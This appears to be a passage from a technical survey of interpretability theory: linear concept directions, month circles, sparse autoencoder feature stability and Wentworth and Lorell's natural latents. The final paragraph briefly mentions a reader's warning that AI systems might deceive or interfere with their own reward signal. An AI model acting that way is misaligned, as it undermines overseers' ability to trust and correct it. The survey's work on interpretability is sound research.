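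Let *w*₁ be the vector of a context that settles "female", and *w*₀ the vector of one that settles "male". Let Δ be the step from a male token to the matching female one. Jiang and colleagues keep only the part of the loss that concerns these two contexts, in the simplified form

e^(−Δ·*w*₁) + e^(Δ·*w*₀).

With the context vectors fixed, this is the loss of a classifier that separates two points. Gradient descent is known to turn Δ towards the direction that separates them by the widest margin. This direction depends only on *w*₁ and *w*₀, so it is the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman".

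For example, let *w*₁ = (1, 0) and *w*₀ = (0, 1), and let the two steps start at (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles. With very small updates, once the number of updates times their size reaches 10, the steps are about (2.86, −2.40) and (2.40, −2.32). The cosine between them is 0.998, and both are turning towards (1, −1).

If training also updates the context vectors, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal lengths, *w*₁ − *w*₀ converges to the same direction. A concept then has matching directions in the context vectors and the token vectors.

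This match explains why independent concepts come out at right angles. If gender is independent of royalty, settling royalty does not change the odds of "king" against "queen". So

(*f*(royal) − *f*(open))·(*g*(queen) − *g*(king)) = 0,

where the two contexts differ only in whether they settle royalty. If the first difference points in the royalty direction of the token vectors, royalty and gender are at right angles there too.

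Jiang and colleagues simulated three to seven concepts with random dependencies, and gave every context and token its own trainable vector. The average cosine between steps for the same concept was at least 0.97 within token vectors, within context vectors and between the two. Steps for different concepts were nearly at right angles even when the concepts were dependent. The suggested reason is that the steps are long while the dot products between different concepts stay small. Near-right angles are therefore poor evidence that two concepts are independent in the data.

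They also tested Meta's 2023 language model Llama 2 on 27 concepts, such as verb endings and pairs of languages. Steps for the same concept were partly aligned, and steps for different concepts were almost at right angles. They then took sentences in both French and Spanish and averaged the differences between the context vectors. Of the 27 token concepts, French–Spanish had the highest cosine with this average, though it was lower than in the simulations. The results follow the pattern the theory predicts, but real tokens do not determine every concept ("bank" may concern rivers or money), and the theorem covers only one part of the training loss.

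### Concepts with more than two values

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow concepts with any finite number of values and don't require each token to reveal them. They assume that the context *x* and the next token *y* are independent once the combination of concepts *c* is known. Bayes' rule then gives, for every *c*,

log P(*y* | *x*) = log P(*c* | *x*) + log P(*y* | *c*) − log P(*c* | *x*, *y*).

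If *y* does reveal the concepts, the last term is zero for the combination it reveals. Subtracting the same equation for another token leaves log odds on the left, which are linear in the context vector. With enough different tokens,

*f*(*x*) = *A* log P(*c* | *x*) + *b*,

where log P(*c* | *x*) is a list with one entry per combination of concepts. The context vector is thus a linear function of log beliefs. (The experiments on hidden Markov models fitted linear maps to the beliefs themselves.)

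If the formula holds and two contexts differ only in a binary concept that each makes nearly certain, their vectors differ along a fixed direction by an amount proportional to the change in the concept's log odds. Raising the concept's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.4 to its log odds, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds another 2.3, so the vector moves almost as far the second time.

When tokens don't reveal the concepts, the last term in the Bayes equation leaves an error. Liu and colleagues show that the error is small under three conditions:

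- The context and the token together almost determine the concepts.
- The tokens used in the proof imply similar beliefs about the concepts.
- For every combination *c*, log P(*c* | *x*, *y*) differs by at most a small *δ* between these tokens.

By Bayes' rule, the third condition also means that the log odds between two of these tokens can differ by at most 2*δ* from one context to another. As *δ* shrinks, the context vectors become nearly constant, so a small error doesn't show that log beliefs explain how the vectors vary. The result is most convincing when tokens come close to revealing the concepts.

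Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory on the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 families, using 27 pairs that each differ in one concept. A probe for one concept should respond to that concept's step and not to the others, which was approximately true. But they trained each probe on the same pairs that supplied its step, so its response to that step was almost guaranteed. Its weak response to the other concepts' steps is more informative.

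### Circles of months and curves of years

Some concepts have more than a few possible values. Researchers have found that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve, and that linear probes can recover the latitude and longitude of cities from the models' activations. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive these shapes from how often words occur near each other.

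Word embedding programs learn vectors whose dot products approximate the same log ratio as in Huh and colleagues' argument,

*M*(*i*, *j*) = log [P(*i*, *j*)/(P(*i*)P(*j*))],

where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur close together. The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that *M* depends only on the distance between two words on some scale. For months, it depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

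To see why this gives a circle, take the four seasons. Let *M* be 1 for a season with itself, 0.1 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones. These vectors have exactly the right dot products:

| Season | Circle | Alternating | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | (0.89, 0) | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Spring | (0, 0.89) | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Summer | (−0.89, 0) | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Autumn | (0, −0.89) | −0.22 | 0.39 |

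The first two coordinates place the seasons in order around a circle. The third bends the circle into a saddle, and the fourth is the same for every season. In general, translation symmetry on a circle makes every coordinate a sine or cosine wave. For months and years, *M* falls roughly exponentially as two months or two years get farther apart, so slow waves have larger amplitudes than fast ones. A plot of the two largest components therefore shows a circle for months. Years don't wrap around, so the same calculation gives an open curve with ripples.

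A linear probe can read a date from these coordinates by adding waves, the way a Fourier series approximates a straight line. The bound on the relative squared error falls as 1/*r* for a timeline and 1/√*r* for a map, where *r* is the number of components.

Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with embeddings trained on 3.4 million Wikipedia articles and with the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B. The evidence of agreement is mainly plots, which match closely for months and years. The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves but usually not their absolute size, because it assumes *M* has no negative eigenvalues and the real matrix has many. Exceptions to the symmetry are also visible in the curve of years, which has kinks at the two world wars, and in the word embeddings, where "May" is out of place because it is also a verb. For the 48 contiguous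 US states, which are unevenly spaced, the team had to compute the prediction numerically, and it agreed only qualitatively.

The proofs concern word embeddings, but the geometry doesn't depend on the months appearing together. The team erased all month–month co-occurrences from the statistics, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in a circle in the right order. Other words supply the missing information, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". If the time of year *t* is a latent variable that changes each word's frequency, and words are independent once *t* is known, then

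P(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*)P(*j*)[1 + *K*(*tᵢ* − *tⱼ*)],

where *tᵢ* is the season in which word *i* peaks. The symmetry then follows from the latent variable. A handful of seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

Binary attributes give straight steps by a similar argument. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, define words by such attributes and derive their co-occurrences from them. In a simple version, gender and royalty take the values +1 and −1, and *M* is a sum of one term per attribute:

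*M*(*i*, *j*) = *β*₁*a*₁*b*₁ + *β*₂*a*₂*b*₂,

where *a* and *b* are the attributes of the two words. The vector (√*β*₁*a*₁, √*β*₂*a*₂) has the right dot products, and with these vectors, king − man + woman is exactly queen. This pattern also survives when all the word pairs in the analogy are missing from the corpus.

A program that only fits word co-occurrences arranges the months in a circle, so a circle of months in a language model's activations is weak evidence that the model does any special reasoning about calendars.

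### A large dictionary of directions

A language model must represent thousands of concepts, often more than its activations have dimensions. The sparse model of activations assumes that only a few are active at a time:

*h* = *Dz*.

Here *h* is the activation vector, with *d* dimensions. The columns of the dictionary *D* are *F* directions, where *F* may be much larger than *d*. The list *z* contains the strength of each direction in *h*, and at most *k* of its entries are non-zero.

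Sparsity can make the dictionary unique. If *k* = 2, every activation lies in a plane spanned by two dictionary directions, and *F* = 100 directions give 4,950 such planes. Suppose each plane contains 4,951 data points, no two of them on the same line through zero. Another dictionary of the same size also has at most 4,950 planes, so for each original plane, one of the other dictionary's planes must contain at least two of its points. Two such points determine a plane, so both dictionaries have the same planes. They also have the same directions, because each direction is the line where the planes containing it meet.

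The standard theorem generalises this to any *k*. The dictionary is unique up to order and scale under these conditions:

- Every set of 2*k* directions is linearly independent.
- The data contain enough varied examples of every combination of *k* directions.
- The sparse model fits exactly, and any rival dictionary has the same *F* and *k*.

These conditions are sufficient, but fewer combinations can be enough. Covering every combination is impossible in practice, because with 16,384 directions and 64 active at a time, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ of them.

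A sparse autoencoder estimates the dictionary by training a small network to compress and rebuild activations:

*z* = *σ*(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc), *ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec.

The function *σ* makes most entries of *z* zero and the rest positive. The columns of *W*_dec are the estimated directions, which researchers call features. Training minimises |*h* − *ĥ*|², usually with either a penalty on the sum of the entries of *z* (an L1 penalty) or a rule that keeps only the *k* largest entries (TopK).

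This procedure departs from the theorem in several ways. The reconstruction isn't exact, and nobody knows the true *F* or *k*. The encoder makes a single pass, so it can miss the best sparse code even when that code is unique. The loss also has many local minima, so training from different starting weights can end in different ones.

The penalty can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose "starts with L" is a unit direction *a*, "lion" adds a unit direction *b* at right angles, and the network's activation for "lion" is *a* + *b*. The true dictionary represents "lion" with two features, whose activations sum to 2. A dictionary that replaces *b* with (*a* + *b*)/√2 uses one feature, with an activation of 1.41, and still represents other words starting with L by *a*. The penalty therefore favours a "lion" feature that absorbs the general one, and "starts with L" no longer activates on "lion".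 The theorem doesn't rule this out, because *b* never occurs without *a*, so the data don't cover all combinations. Any hierarchy of concepts, such as lions and animals, creates the same problem, because the specific concept never occurs without the general one.

### Do two autoencoders find the same features?

A simple test is to train two sparse autoencoders on the same activations with different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features and was trained on the same data in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then matched features one to one across the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if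 it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding features or letting more be active at once reduced it. Many unshared features still had clear interpretations, so a single run misses features that a person would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

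Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they looked for the closest decoder vector in every other run, again with a threshold of 0.7, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. In the table, a feature is stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

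| Type of autoencoder | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| TopK, trained for several values of *k* | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

The most stable type reconstructs the activations worst. More training doesn't remove the instability, since the unstable share of TopK features levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

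The unstable features were not just noise. Individually they rarely reappeared, but together they filled much the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 8 of 100 known features were active at a time. Eighty of the features had generic directions, and autoencoders recovered them almost perfectly. The other 20 all lay in a single plane, and the learned features for that plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is what the uniqueness theorem would lead one to expect, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The data then determine the plane but not the directions within it. (Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.)

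To get more stable dictionaries, they also pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones most likely to reappear, and trained the result briefly. The resulting dictionary explained about as much variance as an ordinary TopK autoencoder and contained mostly stable features, but the method requires training several autoencoders first. They also describe other methods that tie each feature to examples in the data, train on text that the language model itself generated, or order the features so that the first ones must give a good reconstruction alone.

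When a feature reappears across runs, that is evidence that it does not depend on the random seed. In a control with an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still received plausible automatic explanations. But stability is only statistical identifiability, so a stable feature can still be wrong. For example, if the penalty favours a merged "lion" feature, every run may find it.

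Liu and colleagues compared autoencoder features with supervised probes instead. For each of 27 concepts, they found the feature that correlated best with a probe's estimate of the concept's probability. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four types of autoencoder they trained. The probe isn't ground truth, but a feature that matched the concept exactly should have had a higher correlation.

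### Concepts that don't fit the sparse model

The months of the year form a circle rather than a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for an autoencoder to represent such a curve. A small group of features can span the whole curve, or many features can each cover one stretch, such as a month or two.

Neither way gives a unique answer. Since feature activations can't be negative, three directions at 120 degrees to one another are enough to reach every point of a circle, with at most two active at once. Rotating all three by the same angle works equally well, so two autoencoders may both capture the circle without sharing any of the features that represent it. Someone who examined the features one at a time might never notice the circle.

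Concepts that persist over time make the assumption of sparsity less plausible. A document's language, topic and style may all stay the same for thousands of tokens, which means that many concepts can be active at every token. The usual autoencoder also treats each token's activation separately, so it ignores the order of the tokens, which could help separate concepts. Suppose a slow variable *s* and a fast variable *q* are independent Gaussians with variance one. Successive values of *s* have a correlation of 0.9, and successive values of *q* have none. As with the exam abilities, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two mixtures that look just as independent at any one moment. But each mixture has a covariance of 0.45 with the other's next value, so a method that uses the order of the tokens could reject them.

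### Reading a direction and moving along it

A successful probe shows that a concept is decodable, but the probe's weights need not point along the concept's direction. Suppose two concepts have the directions *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (1, 1), and the activation is *z*₁*u* + *z*₂*v*. The probe that reads *z*₁ alone has weights (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises *z*₁ by 2 and lowers *z*₂ by 1, because (1, −1) = 2*u* − *v*. Changing only the first concept requires adding a multiple of *u*. An intervention that adds the probe's weights could therefore wrongly suggest that the network does not represent the two concepts separately.

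The length of a step also says little about its effect. Picozzi predicts the effect of a small change *δ* in the activations from the quadratic form

KL ≈ ½ *δ*ᵀ*Gδ*,

where KL is the divergence between the output probabilities before and after the change. The matrix *G* combines the sensitivity of those probabilities to the last layer with the derivatives of the layers in between. In 99 tests on 11 models, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. If *δ*ᵀ*Gδ* is close to zero along a direction, small steps there barely change the next-token prediction, however accurately a probe reads the concept.

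Interventions also helped show which autoencoder features matter. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions that left out some features. Leaving out stable features, which reappear across runs, raised the next-token loss substantially. Leaving out four times as many unstable features, to compensate for their lower activity, had a much smaller effect. So stable features, on the whole, carry more of the information the network uses.

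Changing a network's activations can test whether it relies on a concept. For example, a network asked which month comes five months after November could answer by rotating around a circle that represents the months, or by recalling the answer from its training data. If it relies on the circle, moving the activation for November one twelfth of the way round, to December's position, should change the answer from April to May. The same shift should work for intervals absent from training. Karkada and colleagues cite studies in which language models use circular representations for this kind of addition.

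## Natural latents: when one model's variable is a function of another's

A researcher who probes a network for the months of the year already has the concept in mind, and has to repeat the test for each new network. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a generative model of the same environment. Their models give the same predictions for the observables but may use different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure, without looking inside Bob's model, that her latent is a function of his.

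If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, someone who knows the value of Bob's can work out the value of Alice's. This would be useful if Alice is a person and Bob is a trained network. Two models can make the same predictions without their latents being related in this way. With two flips per coin, accounts A and B of the bag of coins make the same predictions, but you can't work out the kind of coin in one account from the kind in the other.

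### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell split the observables into parts *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the two halves of a document. As before, a latent Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once Λ is known. A latent is redundant if either part alone determines it, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. For example, the colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph if any one patch reveals it. A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

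A mediator must account for everything the parts have in common, so adding information to it usually helps, whereas a redundant variable can't contain anything that only one part reveals. The whole of *X*₁, for instance, is a mediator, but it usually isn't redundant because *X*₂ doesn't determine it. A constant is redundant, but it mediates only if the parts are independent.

Both conditions usually hold only approximately. The mutual information I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *Y*) is the average number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces the uncertainty about *X*. The mediation error is I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ), the information that the parts still share once Λ is known. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | *X*₁) and H(Λ | *X*₂).

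Suppose someone draws a coin from the bag of account A, which holds equal numbers of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, and flips it 40 times. Let *X*₁ be the first 20 flips and *X*₂ the last 20. The kind of coin has a mediation error of zero, because the flips are independent once the kind is known. Its redundancy error is about 0.006 bits, because 20 flips nearly always reveal the kind. The kind of coin is therefore very close to a natural latent.

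### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The main theorem is that if Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

In the exact case, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given any value of Λ, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. Both are equal to Λ′, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. So Λ′ has a single value for each value of Λ.

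For the approximate case, split the uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ into the part that *X*₁ would remove and the part that would remain:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; *X*₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, *X*₁).

The last term is at most H(Λ′ | *X*₁), which is a redundancy error. The other term can't decrease if we add *X*₂ to Λ′, and the chain rule for information then gives

I(Λ′; *X*₁ | Λ) ≤ I(*X*₂; *X*₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; *X*₁ | Λ, *X*₂).

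Here the first term on the right is the mediation error, and the second is at most H(Λ′ | *X*₂), the other redundancy error. Altogether,

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ *ε*_med + 2*ε*_red.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias, or chance of heads, is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. Let Λ′ be the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch almost always has the same median, so it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

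Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, only one of the two redundancy errors is non-zero, and the bound improves to 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits, so the bound is fairly tight here.

### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice's latent is natural, and Bob's latent mediates between the same two parts. Alice's latent is then redundant, so it is a function of Bob's. This holds for every mediator Bob might use, so a natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents for the same parts determine each other, so they differ only by relabelling.

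The theorem also has a converse. Suppose Alice's latent mediates, and she wants a guarantee that it is a function of Bob's latent, whichever mediator he uses. Bob could use *X*₁ itself, which mediates because *X*₁ has no remaining variation once it is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her latent must be a function of *X*₂ too. It is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

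The converse depends on allowing Bob such an unhelpful latent. Restricting his choice can make other latents translatable, as the identifiability theorems in earlier sections show. If each coin is flipped three times and we assume there are two kinds of coin, Alice and Bob must agree on the kinds up to relabelling, even though the kind isn't a natural latent here (one flip leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about it). Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes nothing about the form of Bob's model, so it covers fewer latents.

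### When a natural latent exists

Many distributions have no natural latent, because the conditions are strict. In the exact case, redundancy requires *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) with probability 1, and mediation requires *X*₁ and *X*₂ to be independent given that shared value. For example, suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two words from a text in English or French, no word belongs to both languages, and the words are independent given the language. The table of joint probabilities then has an English block and a French block, with zeros everywhere else. The language, which labels the block, is an exact natural latent.

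Information theorists have studied closely related quantities since the 1970s. The common information of Gács and Körner is the largest entropy that a variable can have if either part alone determines it. Wyner's common information is the smallest amount of information about the two parts together that any mediator can contain. The mutual information always lies between the two, and two identities explain the gaps. For a redundant variable Λ,

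I(*X*₁; *X*₂) − H(Λ) = I(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ),

so the gap below the mutual information is the smallest mediation error of any exactly redundant variable. For a mediator Λ,

I(*X*₁, *X*₂; Λ) − I(*X*₁; *X*₂) = I(Λ; *X*₁ | *X*₂) + I(Λ; *X*₂ | *X*₁).

The right side sums the information each part adds about Λ once the other part is known, and the gap above the mutual information is the smallest value of this sum. An exact natural latent exists when both gaps are zero.

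Two flips from the bag of account A are far from this. Every combination of heads and tails is possible, so no variable except a constant is exactly redundant, and the Gács–Körner value is 0. The mutual information is 0.10 bits and Wyner's common information is 0.46 bits. (The 0.2 and 0.8 coins of account A achieve Wyner's minimum, while the coins of account B contain 0.51 bits about the flips.)

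Natural data rarely satisfy strict constraints, so Wentworth and Lorell use examples that satisfy them approximately. One is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Any moderately large chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the detailed states of chunks that are far apart are nearly independent given the temperature. Another is a die of unknown bias, where the first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of the bias. The theorem also works with many parts, but its error bound grows with their number, so they group the rolls into two halves. The third example is a random process in which one component of the state stays fixed while the rest mixes thoroughly. The fixed component should then be a natural latent between an early state and a late one.

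The die and the gas fit the definition less well than this suggests. When the latent is continuous, precise estimates don't make H(Λ | *X*₁) small, because no finite number of rolls determines all the digits of the bias. Rounding the bias reduces this uncertainty but weakens the mediation. Here are approximate figures, in bits, for Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, which share 3.9 bits.

| Latent | Uncertainty after one batch | Information the batches still share |
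|---|---|---|
| Whether the bias is above one half | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Which of ten equal intervals contains the bias | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| The exact bias | Unlimited | 0 |

Larger batches of flips don't remove the conflict. They determine more reliably which of the same ten intervals contains the bias, but they also share more information about where the bias lies within that interval. Latents with a few well-separated values, such as the two kinds of coin or the language of a text, fit the definition much better.

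### From stochastic to deterministic latents

A looser definition, the stochastic natural latent, fits quantities like the bias and the temperature somewhat better. The latent must still mediate between the parts, but neither part has to determine it. Instead, once one part is known, the other must add almost nothing about the latent, so I(Λ; *X*₂ | *X*₁) and I(Λ; *X*₁ | *X*₂) must both be small. For Carol's coin, each is about half a bit. Wentworth and Lorell use "deterministic" for the stricter kind, which is defined by entropies.

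For the looser definition, an earlier paper, also titled *Natural Latents*, shows only that Alice's latent is a stochastic function of Bob's, meaning that hers is independent of the observables once his is known. Hers may contain irrelevant noise. For example, adding a random number to the language label leaves it a stochastic natural latent, but Bob can't work out the number.

In the exact case this matters little, since dropping the noise leaves a deterministic natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that in the approximate case, too, a stochastic natural latent with small errors always implies a deterministic one with comparable errors. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced one in August 2025. A reader of that post illustrated the idea with a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets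 goose pimples, depending on the temperature. Neither observation reveals the exact temperature, but both might reveal whether it is above some threshold, provided that the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature.

The August proof first replaces Λ with a resampled latent Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given *X*₂, so *X*₁ adds no information about Λ′ once *X*₂ is known. The proof then considers latents for which no error can be reduced without increasing another, and merges the values of such a latent until it is a function of *X*₂.

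The first step requires a bound on how much *X*₂ adds about Λ′ once *X*₁ is known. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell claimed that this amount is at most 9*ε* if both redundancy errors of the original latent are at most *ε*. They scaled all the errors down by replacing Λ with a constant most of the time, then approximated the KL divergence by twice the squared Hellinger distance. The Hellinger distance is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the probabilities. Three segments of length at most √(*ε*/2) span a squared distance of at most 9*ε*/2, and doubling this gives 9*ε*.

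Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours working through the proof. The approximation is accurate when the difference between two probabilities is small relative to the probabilities themselves. Scaling shrinks the probabilities and their difference at the same rate, so the approximation never improves. For example, if one probability is four times the other, the true divergence stays about 27 per cent larger than the approximation, however small the probabilities become.

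They also found a counterexample to the bound, which can be illustrated with a medical test. Let *X*₁ be whether a person has a disease, with probability *t*, and let *X*₂ be the result of a test that catches every case but gives equally many false positives. Let Λ be the disease itself. Only a positive result leaves any uncertainty about Λ. That uncertainty is one bit, and positive results have probability 2*t*, so the larger redundancy error is 2*t* bits. The resampled Λ′ is "healthy" after a negative result and a fair coin toss after a positive one. For a healthy person, Λ′ is rarely "ill", and only after a positive result, so the test result is highly informative about Λ′.

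The new error is about 2.6 times the old one when *t* is one in a thousand, and about 25 times when *t* is 10⁻³⁰. The ratio passes 9 only when *t* falls below about 2 in 100 billion, so ordinary numerical searches could easily miss such cases. Wentworth and Lorell's search suggested a worst case of about 8. The disease is a deterministic natural latent with an error of 2*t*, so the example doesn't refute the conjecture.

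In October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the resampling step with a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the average of the KL divergences from each of two distributions to their midpoint. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the argument about distances works without any approximation. If the original redundancy errors are *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, and the resampling uses *X*₁ instead of *X*₂, one new redundancy error is zero and the other is at most

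(2√*ε*₁ + √*ε*₂)².

The bound on the new mediation error has the same form, with *ε*_med in place of *ε*₂. With equal errors, the factor is again 9. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions is never more than 1 bit, even when they differ over a latent with a million bits, so a small value doesn't guarantee a small entropy. Lorell was not sure that the divergence was the right measure. The result also covers only the resampling step.

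Harwood and Gillen continued to work on the original conjecture. Harwood pointed out that two simple latents are always available. If Λ copies *X*₂, the only error is H(*X*₂ | *X*₁), and if Λ is constant, the only error is I(*X*₁; *X*₂). A deterministic natural latent therefore always exists with an error of at most the smallest of

I(*X*₁; *X*₂), H(*X*₁ | *X*₂) and H(*X*₂ | *X*₁).

For two flips from the bag of account A, the constant latent has an error of 0.10 bits, although it contains no information. A small error is therefore meaningful only relative to the mutual information. In the family of distributions that Harwood and Gillen plotted, the best deterministic latent was close to this bound, and its total error appeared to be at most twice that of the best stochastic latent. This supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

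A note at the top of the August 2025 post announces a new proof from August 2026. If it is correct, it would show only that some deterministic latent has errors comparable to those of the die's bias, which add up to about a bit for Carol's coin. It would not make the bias a good natural latent in the strict sense.

None of the theorems in the September 2025 paper depends on how this dispute is resolved. The paper defines redundancy by entropies, so the error bound, both directions of the translation theorem and the proof that a mediator determines every redundant variable all hold without the resampling step. The dispute concerns how widely the theorems apply. Wentworth and Lorell had thought the stricter definition excluded nothing important, but the failure of the first proof left that claim unsupported.

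### Does a trained network meet the assumptions?

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes how the theorem might help to interpret a network. In its example, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and a large neural network learns to predict the same numbers. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, though they may encode other things too. If the researcher finds activations that can be determined from either batch alone, the bias must encode them. If the same activations meet both conditions, they and the bias are approximately equivalent.

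The first assumption is that Alice and the network share the observables and divide them in the same way. This is easy for text, since both can split a document into its first and second halves. They don't have to agree about anything else. One reader objected that AI systems can learn from data that people can't learn much from, and the reply was that the theorem applies to any part of the world the two agree about.

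The assumption of equal predictions is harder to satisfy. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy but not for differences in predictions, and even a very small difference in predictions can come with a large difference in latents. Suppose *X*₁ is a random string of a million bits sent through a channel and *X*₂ is what comes out. Alice thinks the channel copies the string, Bob thinks the output is unrelated noise, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit string, while Bob's is empty. But the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, or 0.00005 bits per bit of the string, so a modest multiple of the divergence cannot bound the difference between their latents. Mode blindness in masked models is a similar case, in which models that disagree greatly can differ very little in average loss.

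Finally, the network's latent has to mediate. This is automatic in a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a single state forward. The network generates the second half of a document from its state at the midpoint, so under its own predictions the two halves are independent given that state. A natural latent between the halves must then be a function of the state. If the state is much smaller than the text, this is informative about what the network has kept.

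A transformer has no such bottleneck, because its attention heads can use the activations at every earlier position. Together these activations mediate, but they may contain the whole first half, which trivially determines any natural latent. To learn something more specific, a researcher would have to find a smaller set that still mediates, by checking that the remaining activations add almost nothing to the predictions.

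Even then, the theorem implies only that some function recovers Alice's latent. That function may be too complicated for a linear probe, so the latent may not be decodable in the usual sense, and the network may not use it. For example, Cagnetta and Christensen's word-counting transformers hold enough information to identify the topic of a long document, because the counts mediate between its two halves. But these transformers don't rely on stored topics, and we can't use natural latents to distinguish them from transformers that do.

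The numerical evidence from Wentworth, Lorell, Harwood and Gillen comes from small artificial distributions, not trained networks. As a test on real datasets, the August 2025 post suggests looking for three variables such that each mediates between the other two. Each is then a stochastic natural latent for the other two, and a researcher could look for the constraint that links them. One of the three variables could be a network's activations.

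### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's larger aim is to explain why different minds might share concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different kinds of minds in the same environment will converge on similar high-level concepts, because the environment favours them. Wentworth and Lorell cite some evidence for this. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already narrowed down its possible meanings. Networks contain structures that people can interpret, and separately trained networks resemble one another, with the reservations described earlier.

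Natural latents offer a possible mechanism. A system with limited capacity that predicts one part of its environment from another would benefit from keeping the smallest mediator, while a system that must not depend on any single input would benefit from tracking the largest redundant variable. When a natural latent exists, it is both of these variables. This argument about what training or evolution would favour is informal, and the theorems don't establish it. How common natural latents are in complex environments is also an open question.

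If the hypothesis is right, telling an AI system what people want would be easier. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* points out that people care about friends and trees rather than the positions of particles, so a system that pursues human goals needs to represent those concepts. If a concept is a natural latent, any system that makes the same predictions and has a mediator for the relevant parts of the world already has the information in it. The system's designers would still have to find that information and connect it to the system's goals. A reader of the post warned that using natural latents this way could run into familiar problems with deception, or with systems that interfere with their own reward signal.

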